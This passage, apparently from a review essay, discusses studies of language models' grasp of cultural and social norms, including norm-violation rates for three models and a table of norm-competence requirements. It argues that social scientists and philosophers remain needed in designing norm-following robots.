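A language model, like a person, may know a great deal about etiquette and still be rude. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines how models behave in open conversation. It distinguishes norms between people, which a model should consider when it gives advice, from norms between a person and an AI system, which the model itself should follow. Table manners belong to the first group, while the Canadian norm of not discussing someone's wealth or relationships uninvited belongs to both.

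For each norm, the researchers generated 40 prompts by combining four kinds of request with five scenarios, each with and without the country named. A second language model then judged whether the replies broke the norm. The table shows how often they did.

| Model | Norms between people, country not named | Norms between people, country named | Norms towards the user, country not named | Norms towards the user, country named |
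|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Naming the country clearly improved only Gemini's advice. All three models broke fewer norms for Western countries such as Sweden and the United Kingdom than for China and South Korea.

Cheng and colleagues present these figures as a demonstration, and no human experts checked the model that acted as judge. If such judges condemn behaviour as readily as the models in the metanorms study, some of the violations may not be real. The models are also several generations old. The distinction between the two kinds of norm is probably the more lasting contribution, because a robot that gives good advice about table manners may still interrupt people at dinner.

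### Do data make collaboration unnecessary?

An engineer could conclude from these results that a team no longer needs surveys, fieldwork, philosophers or anyone else from outside engineering. Psychologists spent years collecting norms for libraries and boardrooms, and a language model can now produce them in seconds. If its estimates are better than nearly any individual's, the engineer could connect it directly to the robot.

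Some of this is right. The table compares the results of these tests with the main requirements for norm competence that Malle, Bello and Scheutz set out in 2019.

| What a norm-competent machine must do | What the tests found |
|---|---|
| Put a norm into words | Over 96% correct for short written stories |
| Connect norms with contexts | Good for the United States, if the prompt names the context |
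| Recognise the context | Fairly good from comic strips, still uncertain for real rooms |
| Represent how strongly people demand a norm | Models predict average approval well but exaggerate the reactions to violations |
| Represent how many people follow a norm | Not measured |
| Learn the norms of a particular community | Weak, even for whole countries |
| Resolve conflicts between norms | Hardly tested |

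The first two rows show real progress. Malle and his colleagues had complained that most learning programs acquired behaviour but no norms that they could report. A team using their method could now have a language model draft the initial list of norms, and spend its time having people on the ward correct it.

The models also weaken one premise of the case for collaboration, that a machine needs an exact specification of a norm to act on it. GPT-4.5 predicted Americans' opinions of the rules about whistling or crying very well, though nobody had specified those rules for it. People still need a specification to inspect a robot's norms or change one. SONAR's designers had a language model talk to people but kept the norms in rules outside it, which still makes sense.

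The lower rows of the table are harder to fill with more internet text. Communities rarely write down what all their members take for granted, and people who do write about norms are often complaining. Somebody still has to ask or watch the people in a particular building to find out what they expect.

Social scientists also discovered most of these weaknesses. Strimling and his co-authors work at institutes for futures studies, analytical sociology and education, among others. They adapted a method that the psychologists Price and Bouffard used in 1974, pairing behaviours with situations. Researchers could see that the models make countries look too similar only because they had the survey of 90 societies, conducted in 41 language versions. Bicchieri co-wrote the study on metanorms, and its questions about what onlookers would do and should do follow her distinction between empirical and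 normative expectations. The difference between close friends and acquaintances comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on strong and weak ties.

By comparison, Chowdhury and her colleagues, who all work in a computing department, had to settle the correct answers largely among themselves. This was good enough for norms about knocking on doors and dropping litter, but it would not have worked for norms people disagree about, which are the ones a robot is most likely to get wrong.

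Social scientists will still be needed after a model passes better tests, because norms change and a model trained on older text cannot detect that its information is out of date. Someone has to repeat the surveys. That work could be done separately from the engineers and published, so this argument supports continued social science more strongly than it supports joint projects.

The argument for keeping philosophers and political theorists involved is different, because better data would not answer their questions. Even a perfect prediction of what a community approves of doesn't show that the community is right. Delphi's creators recognised this when they brought in principles of justice to correct the crowd's judgements. If the relatives and nurses on a ward disagree about noise, a perfect model would predict the disagreement, but people on the ward would still have to decide whose wishes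 the robot should follow.
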